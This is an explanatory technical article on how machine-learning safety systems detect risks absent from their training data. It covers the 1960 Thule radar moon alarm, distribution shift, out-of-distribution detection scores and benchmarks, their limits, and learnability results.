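# How AI-based safety systems handle risks they were not trained on

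## What counts as a novel risk for a safety system trained on past data

Many safety systems now learn to recognize danger from records of past cases. They monitor road traffic, hospital patients, the weather, disease outbreaks and online content, and they raise an alarm or act when something new resembles the bad cases in their training data, the examples they learned from. A novel risk is a hazard or kind of harm that has no examples in that data. Long before machine learning, warning systems had trouble with things their builders had not considered, and one of the best-documented cases involves a radar.

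### The Thule alarm

In 1960 the United States was building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of radars in Greenland, Alaska and England that would give at least 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack across the Arctic. On 5 October 1960, days after the Greenland site at Thule began operating, the rising moon set off a level-five alarm, the highest level, at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. The Thule radar swept the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force's own account, the moon entered the lower beam and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one.

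The system predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, did the same, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department. According to Stone and Banner (2000), in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, a captain at the radar suspected a malfunction, switched off the transmitter in the sector that was producing the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and worked out that they came from the moon. Nobody disputes that cause, but Stone and Banner's date for the event, 6 September, conflicts with both government histories. Popular versions tend to be more dramatic. For example, Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats a figure of 99.9 percent certainty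 of attack, which appears in neither history's account of the alarm.

The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the document does not mention the moon. But the radar was powerful enough for its pulses to travel past Russia, bounce off the moon and return after 2.6 seconds. On the screens, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, these echoes looked exactly like those from much nearer missiles. A radar judges distance by an echo's delay, and one that sends pulses in quick succession can match a late echo to a recent pulse. Stone and Banner describe a remedy in which the radar changed frequency about every two seconds, so that the moon's echo would always return on a frequency the radar had already left.

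Later false alarms came from vehicles driving near the reflectors and from signal generators that technicians used for maintenance. By 1961, satellites and their fragments were setting off both the Thule and the Alaska radars. Engineers removed each cause after it had produced alarms.

Engineers wrote the rules for BMEWS; it did not learn them from data. But the rules depended on an assumption that every trained system shares, that any signal comes from something its makers had considered. In a trained system, the set of things considered is whatever the training data contains, which is harder to inspect because nobody writes it down.

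### From input to alarm

Developers label each training example with the answer they want the system to give, such as "pedestrian", "tumour" or "threat". Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels on most of the examples. When the model receives a new input, it extracts features, the properties that helped to tell the labels apart during training, and uses them to calculate a score for each label. If the score for a label that indicates danger crosses a threshold, the system sounds an alarm, applies the brakes or calls a person.

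Nothing in that sequence checks whether the input resembles anything in the training data. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Can you trust your Agent?* about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions to take. Plain reinforcement learning algorithms return an output whatever they receive, so they fail without warning in unfamiliar situations. The same is true of a model that must pick one label from a fixed list.

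Developers usually measure accuracy on examples that they kept out of training but took from the same source. This measures performance on the training distribution, meaning the situations the training data came from and how often each occurred. The system will be as accurate in actual use only if it encounters the same situations at the same rates.

How often each kind of case occurs matters as much as the range of cases. Training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases and better on common ones, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). A hypothetical scan reader that is right on 99% of common cases and 70% of rare ones would be 98.7% accurate where rare cases make up 1% of scans. At a hospital where they make up 30%, its accuracy would fall to 90.3%, even though the model is the same and every kind of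 scan there was in its training data. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem for imaging systems that developers train at a university hospital and then install in one that treats, say, military veterans or rural patients.

Testing on data from the same source can also hide that a model gives right answers for bad reasons. In an example from the same study, a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its accuracy will look fine as long as the test pictures also show bears in snow.

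### Traffic signs and the ways data can shift

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed it to work and shown that it does so safely. For a driver-assistance system, this might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Even inside this domain, a system can meet inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show this.

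One example is a sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the car's operational design domain, and the manufacturer never promised that the car could read it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the model may not learn it if only a few training images show it. The model may also fail to learn another European sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign. The car may misread any of the three, but the manufacturer can argue that the car was used where it shouldn't have been only if the sign was Chinese.

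An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a source other than the training distribution. A rare European road sign may be poorly covered by the training data, or missing from it, even when the car is within its domain, the conditions its makers said it could drive in. The National Academies call many of these settings "open worlds", in which new kinds of object, vehicle or disease will turn up even inside the domain. A system also can't always tell when it has left its domain. For example, a car that relies on a camera to check for fog can misjudge the conditions if the camera software makes a mistake.

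Hodge and colleagues distinguish two ways the data can change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes, but *p(y|x)*, the probability that *y* is the correct label for input *x*, stays the same. A blurred stop sign is an example, as is a stop sign at night for a model trained on daytime pictures. The input looks different, but the correct label is still "stop".

Semantic shift concerns the labels. In the sense most relevant to novel risks, it means that inputs belong to a class the system has no label for, such as a road sign introduced after training ended. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly to include "concept shift", where the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, stays the same but the correct labels for them, described by *p(y|x)*, change, as when a familiar sign acquires a new legal meaning.

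Hodge and colleagues note that a car may need to handle a blurred sign differently from one it has never seen. Slowing down and getting closer may make the blurred sign legible, but it will not help the car work out what a new sign means.

### Three cases

Covariate and semantic shift describe data, so they don't show whether anyone is in danger. Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Haider and colleagues say that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision, and the moon that radar detected over Thule posed no threat. A safety assessment therefore has to consider the hazard as well as the input, as the automotive standard ISO 21448 does when it treats unknown hazardous conditions as a separate concern. Three cases recur across very different systems.

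**A known hazard can appear in an unfamiliar form.** The National Academies reproduce pictures of stop signs in ordinary and harsh conditions, and say that a system trained on the first set would have difficulty with the second. The training data includes the hazard, a junction where traffic must stop, but not how it looks in bad weather. Strictly speaking, this is not a novel risk, but a system can miss it just as completely. It is covariate shift in a setting where errors can cause harm. The odd appearance of the picture itself helps with detection.

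**A new hazard that looks ordinary.** On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion. Pickup trucks are common, and "pickup truck" was the right label, but this one was dangerous because it was moving in the opposite direction to the way it faced. Even if the training data contained a few such tows, the incident fits this category because familiar parts were combined in a way that made the usual inference wrong.

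**A hazard outside the system's sensors or labels.** Wainstein and colleagues record that submarines could launch missiles from off the American coast, on trajectories that the northern BMEWS radars could not be expected to detect. Adjusting thresholds at Thule would not have helped. The Air Force needed other sensors, and a dedicated network of eight coastal radars did not become fully operational until 1971. A missing label has a similar effect. The European car's camera records the Chinese sign, but if the system can only choose among European signs, it will misclassify it.

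The three kinds of risk overlap, since a new hazard that looks ordinary usually has no label of its own either. But an existing label seems to fit it, which makes it the hardest of the three to notice. A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares them with what the model has already learned to represent. The National Academies explain that deep learning systems learn to represent only those aspects of an image that the training task requires. If a new class of object differs from the old ones in some respect that never varied in the training data, the model may have no feature that registers the difference, and so may represent the new object much like the old ones. Two objects can have the same shape and texture but call for opposite responses. Hodge and colleagues describe this problem as a large difference in meaning without a corresponding difference in features.

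A hazard with no sensor is harder for the system, which receives no signal at all, but people can look for it by reading the specification and asking what it leaves out, as American planners did with submarines. This check misses a new hazard that looks ordinary, because the sensor is there and the category appears to be covered. The output is also confident, so the first sign of trouble may well be an accident.

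The Thule alarm was the reverse case, in which a harmless object looked like a known hazard. The echo alone was not enough to show that the object was harmless. That took other information, from the missing impact predictions and from a captain's attempt at switching off the transmitter.

### What has to happen after something new appears

A self-driving car may encounter a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its model was trained. The car first has to detect that the vehicle is unfamiliar, then decide whether that matters, since most unfamiliar things do not. If it does, the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down, and may have to hand control to a person. Afterwards, developers collect examples of the new vehicle, retrain the model and check it again, which the National Academies treat as a requirement for any system in an open world. Developers also try to anticipate such vehicles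 before they appear. A failure at any of these steps can undo good work at the others. For example, detecting the vehicle is of little use if the car has no safe way to stop.

### Two measures of detection

Most published research concerns the first link. A typical detector gives each input a novelty score, which should rise as the input becomes less familiar. Researchers mostly use two statistics to report how well this works.

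AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means "accepted as familiar".

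In a small example, 20 images of familiar signs have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five images of unfamiliar signs have scores of 12.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40. The sign at 12.5 outscores 12 familiar images, the sign at 18.5 outscores 18, and the other three outscore all 20. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in 90 of the 100 possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, so AUROC is 0.90. To accept 95% of the familiar images, or 19 out of 20, the threshold must be 19. Two of the five unfamiliar signs score below it, so FPR@95 is 40%.

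A second detector could give the familiar images the same scores and all five unfamiliar signs a score of 18.5. Each sign would score higher than 18 familiar images, so AUROC would again be 0.90. But all five would now fall below the threshold, and FPR@95 would be 100%. The two metrics differ because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while a deployed system has to use one. Hodge and colleagues therefore want safety requirements to specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of a general demand for a "robust" detector.

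Both figures depend on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. Good results on Chinese signs show only that a detector can pick out Chinese signs, and the hazards of most concern are the ones nobody had available to test. Neither figure measures harm, so a detector could have an excellent AUROC even if it flagged the moon every night and missed one backwards truck. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "in-distribution" as a synonym for safe, and Haider and colleagues found in their experiments that harmless novelties are difficult to tell apart from potentially unsafe ones.

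## How detectors score an input as unfamiliar

Most detectors leave a trained model as it is and compute a novelty score from numbers it already produces. In a classifier, these are the feature vector *f(x)*, a long list of numbers that describes the input *x*, and the logits *z*, the scores for each label that the network's last layer calculates from the features. A detector can use either or both. Papers differ on whether a high score means "familiar" or "unfamiliar". Here, a higher score always means a less familiar input, so some formulas have the opposite sign from their published versions.

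### Confidence scores

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For label *i*,

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the highest of these probabilities as a baseline detector. If even the highest is low, the model has no clear favourite among its labels, and the detector treats the input as unfamiliar:

*S(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ*

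The energy score, which Weitang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, works on the raw logits. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, define it as the negative log-sum-exp:

*E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 8 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −6. Energy is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the log-sum-exp is almost equal to it, so the energy scores for these two cases are −8.00 and −1.00. Energy can therefore identify an input that gives the model little evidence for any label, even when softmax gives one label a high probability.

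Both scores can fail on an input that a person would find obviously out of place. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. With hypothetical logits, the calculation might go like this:

| Input | Logits (cat, dog) | Highest probability | *S(x)* | *E(x)* |
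|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 8, 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | −8.00 |
| Cat | 5, 3 | 0.881 | 0.119 | −5.13 |

The airplane gets the lower novelty score on both measures, so any threshold that rejected it would also reject the cat. This can happen when the airplane strongly shows a feature that separated cats from dogs in training. If that feature was pointed ears, for example, a tail fin might count as strong evidence for a cat.

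### Distance scores

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The detector first runs the training examples through the network and computes the mean feature vector *μᵢ* for each label. It then computes a covariance matrix *C*, which records how much the features vary around those means and how they vary together. A new input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

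*M(x) = minᵢ (f(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μᵢ)*

The matrix rescales each direction by its usual spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 units in the first feature adds 1 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 16.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly elliptical cloud. A method that Yiyou Sun and colleagues published in 2022 drops this assumption and measures the distance to the *k*th nearest training example, *xₖ*:

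*D(x) = ‖f(x) − f(xₖ)‖*

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, for instance, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) scale all feature vectors to the same length and then use the fifth nearest neighbour. The drawback is that the detector has to store the training examples' features and search them for every new input.

Either distance would flag the airplane if its features were far from those of cats and dogs, but a network can learn to tell cats from dogs without placing the features of airplanes far from both.

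### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, without labels, and some generative models can assign a probability density *p(x)* to any new input. The novelty score is then

*L(x) = −log p(x)*

Christopher Bishop used density estimates for novelty detection in 1994. This approach models the training distribution explicitly, but it has a well-known failure. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, can assign higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reproduces this result. According to Li and colleagues, such models tend to rely more on correlations between neighbouring pixels than on what the picture shows.

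### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, changes the training itself. Developers collect a second set of examples that belong to none of the labels and train the model to be undecided about them. For a model with *K* labels, the quantity that training minimises is

*loss = average of (−log p of the correct label) over familiar examples + α × average of (−(1/K) Σⱼ log pⱼ) over outliers*

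The second term is smallest when all labels have equal probability, and *α* sets its weight. In the cat-dog example, the airplane's logits of 8 and 1 would make that term 3.50, against a minimum of 0.69 for an even split. Training would push the two logits closer together, and the airplane's softmax novelty score would rise from 0.001 towards 0.5, well above the cat's 0.119. This requires someone to have thought of including airplanes, or something like them, among the outliers.

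### Results on images

OpenOOD is a shared platform for testing detectors on the same data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare about 40 methods. The largest test treats the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, a standard photo collection, as familiar. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain other kinds of object, and the far-OOD images come from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. A smaller version, ImageNet-200, uses 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes.

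The table lists near-OOD AUROC first, then far-OOD AUROC. It includes ASH, a 2023 method that alters the features before computing an energy-type score, because ASH did best on ImageNet-1K among detectors added to an ordinary trained model.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
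| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.816 / 0.932 | 0.711 / 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 / 0.785 | 0.824 / 0.939 | 0.782 / 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.848 / 0.890 | not tested |

No method performs best in every test. ASH is the weakest of the six on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet-1K, but it loses much of its advantage when the classifier is a transformer instead of a ResNet, the older type of network used for these figures. Outlier exposure does well on near-OOD images, but Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resembled one of the near-OOD test sets in the CIFAR tests. They excluded generative models, partly because nobody had shown that these worked at ImageNet's scale.

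Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect in every row. On ImageNet this is partly by construction, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections into near and far by how well detectors performed on them. The size of the gap is still informative. On ImageNet-1K, the best far-OOD figure is 0.957 and the best near-OOD figure is 0.782, which means that even the best near-OOD detector puts more than a fifth of random pairs in the wrong order.

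OpenOOD also reports FPR@95, but it counts unfamiliar inputs as the positives. Its figure is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. This reverses the more common definition, so readers can't compare the two figures directly.

The AUROC results have held up. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) re-implemented six of the methods and matched four of the near-OOD figures to within 0.02 of a percentage point. But progress on near-OOD images has been slow. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) raises the near-OOD AUROC on the same ResNet from 0.760 to 0.793 with an add-on to the softmax score.

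Zhang and colleagues then made the test more realistic by adding corrupted and restyled pictures of the familiar classes, a form of covariate shift that a good detector should accept. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than 0.10 for most methods, and from 0.760 to 0.608 for maximum softmax. A detector like that would often flag a blurred dog as a new kind of object, and in a safety system it would raise false alarms about hazards the system already knows.

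The newest broad comparison, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), uses harder pictures. They come from ImageNet's own validation set, where human labellers had wrongly assigned unfamiliar objects to one of the 1,000 classes. For example, a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, was labelled "electric ray". The team started with 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had been unable to place in any class. Two annotators checked each image, and a third checked those they disagreed on. The team kept 655 images of 522 kinds of object.

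Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, from DINOv3, a very large pretrained network, with a refined Mahalanobis score. The best detector for an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 80.2% of unfamiliar inputs. No combination got below 51%, even when the comparison included models that match images with text. Mahalanobis scores worked best for six of the eight classifiers, although they did poorly in OpenOOD. In all six cases, the winning version first scaled the feature vectors to equal length, so a small change to a method can reverse its ranking.

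These images are an extreme case, because each had already fooled a person. ImageNet's training pictures went through a similar labelling process and may contain some of the same mistakes, so a few of the "unfamiliar" fish may not be new to the model. But these images come from the same source as the familiar ones, while older test sets often differ from ImageNet in style or origin as well as content, and a detector can use those differences. For one large classifier, the best FPR@95 was 3.8 times as high on these images as on NINCO.

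### Materials: a test outside image classification

Image classifiers sort inputs into classes, which tends to group their features into clusters, but many scientific models predict a quantity instead. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index. They divided materials by composition or crystal structure, trained each network on the larger group and treated the smaller one as unfamiliar. For instance, a network might be trained without carbides and then tested on them. Five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the materials gave 264 settings after they dropped those with too few unfamiliar examples.

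Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. The detector with the highest mean AUROC, which compares the directions of feature vectors, averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings.

To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, directly on features labelled "familiar" and "unfamiliar". No real detector could have those labels in advance. For refractive index and shear modulus, the probe's mean AUROC was about 0.60, against 0.52 for the average detector, so the features held some information that the detectors did not use. The gap was modest, since the best single detector came within 0.04 of the probe. For the other three tasks, the probe was at chance too. The networks had apparently discarded the difference between the two groups because their predictions did not depend on it.

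In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's predictions were no worse on the unfamiliar materials, so a missed warning would have done no harm. Where predictions did get worse, the distance and density scores tended to work better when the error was larger, but they still did not reliably show which predictions could be trusted. Refusing the inputs with the highest novelty scores achieved 14% to 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors. Yu and colleagues did not test ensembles or outlier exposure.

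### The argument that the scores measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues argue that failures like these have no simple fix. A detector is supposed to tell whether an input came from a different distribution, but distance scores measure whether the input's features are unusual, and confidence scores measure whether the model is unsure which of its labels to assign. Inputs from a different distribution often have unusual features or leave the model unsure. When they don't, the detector will be wrong, however accurately it computes its score.

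Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks). It classified new pictures from these classes with 95% accuracy, and they then tested it on pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's training had not required it to learn a feature that separates dogs from cats.

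Training on only three classes is artificially narrow, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with networks trained on all of ImageNet-1K. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, with each image correctly labeled as one or the other. If even the oracle can't separate held-out examples, the features probably don't contain the difference, and a better scoring formula won't recover it. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, the oracle made substantial errors. A detector could in principle do better than a linear oracle, because Mahalanobis distance is a quadratic function of the features and could find a pattern that a straight boundary misses. The materials study is some evidence that this matters little, because its non-linear probe gave nearly the same results as its linear one.

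The oracle test also showed that detectors fall well short of what the features allow. Li and colleagues reduced the features to a small number of directions, using the unfamiliar images to choose how many, and this raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on two others, so a developer who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't tell which directions to keep.

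Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with different detectors. Across 19 settings, a classifier with access to the answers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no ordinary detector closed the gap. Balachandran also found that a bad score can result from a flawed test. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, on a class of office memos that was supposed to be unfamiliar but had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

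Confidence scores can make familiar inputs look unfamiliar when those inputs are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with unfamiliar ones, AUROC was around 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related problem with mislabelled training data, where familiar inputs that the model misclassifies with low confidence receive much the same scores as new ones.

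The other weakness is high confidence in a wrong label, as in the airplane example. Li and colleagues measured it with 14 image classifiers and three sets of unfamiliar images. Maximum softmax had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the averages for energy and two other confidence scores were also above 60%, so most of the unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. The models mistook pictures of striped textures for known objects so easily that the scores did about as well as chance at detecting them.

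They report even higher figures for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted at least 95% of examples from a second collection, based on image captions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the caption data uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting those examples may be correct. A third collection, built from questions and answers, is a better test, and the model accepted 83% to 88% of its examples.

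### Why the usual remedies fall short

**Ensembles.** Several models trained on the same data may disagree about an unfamiliar input, and researchers use this disagreement as a sign of novelty. The idea divides a model's uncertainty in two:

*total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between models*

The models disagree because there isn't enough data to settle which one is right. Li and colleagues reply that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment, which estimated this uncertainty for the last layer of a three-class network, detection got worse as the training set grew. That layer is a simple linear function, which enough data will determine. Whole networks can agree on every training example and still differ elsewhere, so a deep ensemble may keep some useful disagreement.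 This isn't guaranteed, though, and if every member has learned that pointed shapes mean "cat", they will all mistake the airplane for a cat.

**Outlier training.** Li and colleagues confirmed that outlier exposure improves detection on most image tests. It did not help with handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered pictures, because the model had learned to assign low confidence to so many inputs. A developer can instead add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues tested this on a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of everything else. The network identified bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups, but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

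Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, and detection improves. The largest network Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, which was trained on internet-scale image data without labels. Even with its features, the oracle had more than 5% error on a difficult near-OOD set, and the best detector performed well below the oracle.

**Generative models.** A density *p(x)* measures how common an input is among familiar data. Deciding whether the input is familiar requires comparing this with how common it is among unfamiliar data, using the ratio *p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)*. Li and colleagues give an example with two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar inputs centred on 0 and one for unfamiliar inputs centred on 2. An input of −2 is rare under the first curve, so a perfect model of the familiar data gives it a high novelty score. But it is far rarer under the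 second curve, so it is almost certainly familiar. Scoring inputs by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring higher values as more unfamiliar gives 0.921, the best possible, although it does not use a sensible model of the familiar data.

Density also depends on how finely the model divides its inputs into categories. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that learns the frequency of breeds will score every dog as less familiar than any cat, which is useless for detecting pictures that show neither animal.

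Together, these arguments show that none of the methods can be relied on to detect a kind of novelty that nobody specified. The scores are still useful, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.957 on far-OOD images can flag unfamiliar inputs in a system that would otherwise give no warning. But that result gives little reason for confidence about the next hazard, which may be more like the dog.

### Large pretrained models

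The main reply to Li and colleagues is that few developers now start with a network trained only on images of cats, airplanes and trucks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DINOv2 with a simple classifier added did better on both near-OOD and far-OOD images than a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text, was clearly better on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD ones. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining usually helps, but they object that it does not make the score measure the right thing.

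Vision-language models allow a different kind of detector, which compares an image with words. The developer lists the familiar labels and adds a large number of "negative" labels for other things. The model gives each image a similarity to each label, and the detector computes

*N(x) = total for negative labels / total for all labels*

where each label contributes exp(similarity / 0.01). Suppose the airplane has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat", 0.18 to "dog" and 0.28 to a negative label, "airplane". Its novelty score is then 0.9996. The classifier with two labels had no way to express that the picture looked like something else, and the extra word provides one.

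Results from 2026 suggest that this works better on inputs that differ greatly from familiar ones than on inputs that resemble them. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a version of CLIP with carefully chosen negative labels had an AUROC of 0.967 on the more distant Textures dataset but 0.842 on the closer NINCO dataset. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on specialised industrial images and found that they generally did worse than detectors built on a model trained for the task. Some methods take their negative labels from a dictionary and others use a language model to suggest plausible outliers, but a hazard that has no name yet can at best match the name of something similar.

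Pretraining also makes these results harder to apply to novel risks. In the benchmarks, an image counts as unfamiliar if its class is missing from the list of labels, but a large model's pretraining data may well have included that class. Li and colleagues found a sharp jump in detection among models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which one of their unfamiliar test sets was taken, so those models had already been trained on the same kinds of object. A new vehicle or disease would not be in the pretraining data, so the published figures for pretrained models probably overstate how well they would detect one.

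Some researchers try to predict errors directly instead of detecting unfamiliarity. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor to judge whether an object detector had missed any person in an image, by comparing the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. At a setting meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 65.1% in those accepted using a nearest-neighbour score. On cartoons, sketches, paintings, bad-weather scenes and other unusual images, the figures were 34.2% with the monitor and 32.8% with nearest neighbours. The monitor had learned from the detector's past mistakes, and most of its advantage disappeared on images that didn't resemble them.

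## What can be guaranteed about false alarms and missed novelties

Benchmark results don't guarantee that a detector will notice the next hazard. Because developers have plenty of familiar inputs, they can guarantee a limit on how often the detector raises false alarms, which are errors on those inputs, without knowing anything about novel ones. Any guarantee against misses, which are errors on novel inputs, requires assumptions about what novel inputs are like.

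### Why familiar data cannot limit misses

Suppose a sensor has produced thousands of readings, all between 10 and 20 or between 30 and 40, and then reports 25. This may be a normal value that had not come up before or a sign of a fault that nobody has seen. The training data would look the same either way, so no analysis of it can determine which it is.

Collecting more normal readings helps with false alarms but not with missed faults. If thousands more arrive and none falls between 20 and 30, a detector that flags readings in that gap will rarely raise a false alarm. But the extra readings don't show what reading a fault would produce. A fault might produce 25, or it might produce 15, which any useful detector would accept as normal.

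Learning theorists write the two errors as one quantity, the risk. If *a* is the share of inputs that are novel,

*risk = (1 − a) × error rate on familiar inputs + a × error rate on novel inputs*

Training data carries information about the first error rate only. The second is unknown, and so, usually, is *a*.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024, extending a 2022 NeurIPS paper), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a method that sees only familiar examples can reduce this risk. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration, the method's risk approaches the lowest its family of detectors allows as examples accumulate. If every possible pair is under consideration, detection is not learnable for any family that includes a real choice between accepting and rejecting. One obstacle is that the two distributions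 can overlap. When both normal operation and a fault can produce a reading of 15, a detector must either accept it and miss some faults or reject it and raise some false alarms.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never overlap and the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension). In ordinary classification, where the training data includes examples of every class, that limit is normally enough to make learning possible. For standard neural networks, they found that a lack of overlap makes detection learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little help in practice. Fang and colleagues concluded that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

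They had also conjectured that limited flexibility would be enough if some detector in the family made no errors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproved this with a family of detectors, each of which accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. Any finite set of training readings leaves infinitely many numbers that could be the exception. A detector trained on those readings must either accept all of these numbers, including the novel one, or reject them all and raise constant false alarms.

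Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that if non-overlap is the only assumption, no method can keep its expected risk below *a*(1 − *a*) in every case. When 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, compared with a risk of 10% for a detector that accepts everything.

### What a minimum gap changes

Detection becomes learnable if novel inputs always stay at least a known distance from familiar ones. The detector accepts any input closer than that distance to a training example and rejects the rest. It can't miss a novel input, because none can be that close. It raises many false alarms at first, but fewer as training examples fill in the familiar region.

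For the sensor, the same data are consistent with 25 being normal or novel, so the verdict depends on what is assumed. If novel readings are always more than 6 units from normal ones, 25 must be normal, because it is only 5 from 20. If the minimum gap is only 3, the detector has to flag 25 until normal readings turn up closer to it. If normal readings are instead assumed to form a single unbroken range, 25 is normal at once.

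Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish cases where some fixed number of examples is enough for a given accuracy from cases where the method eventually succeeds but no such number exists. Knowing the gap guarantees only eventual success. To guarantee that a fixed number is enough, developers must also know a limit on how widely familiar inputs are spread.

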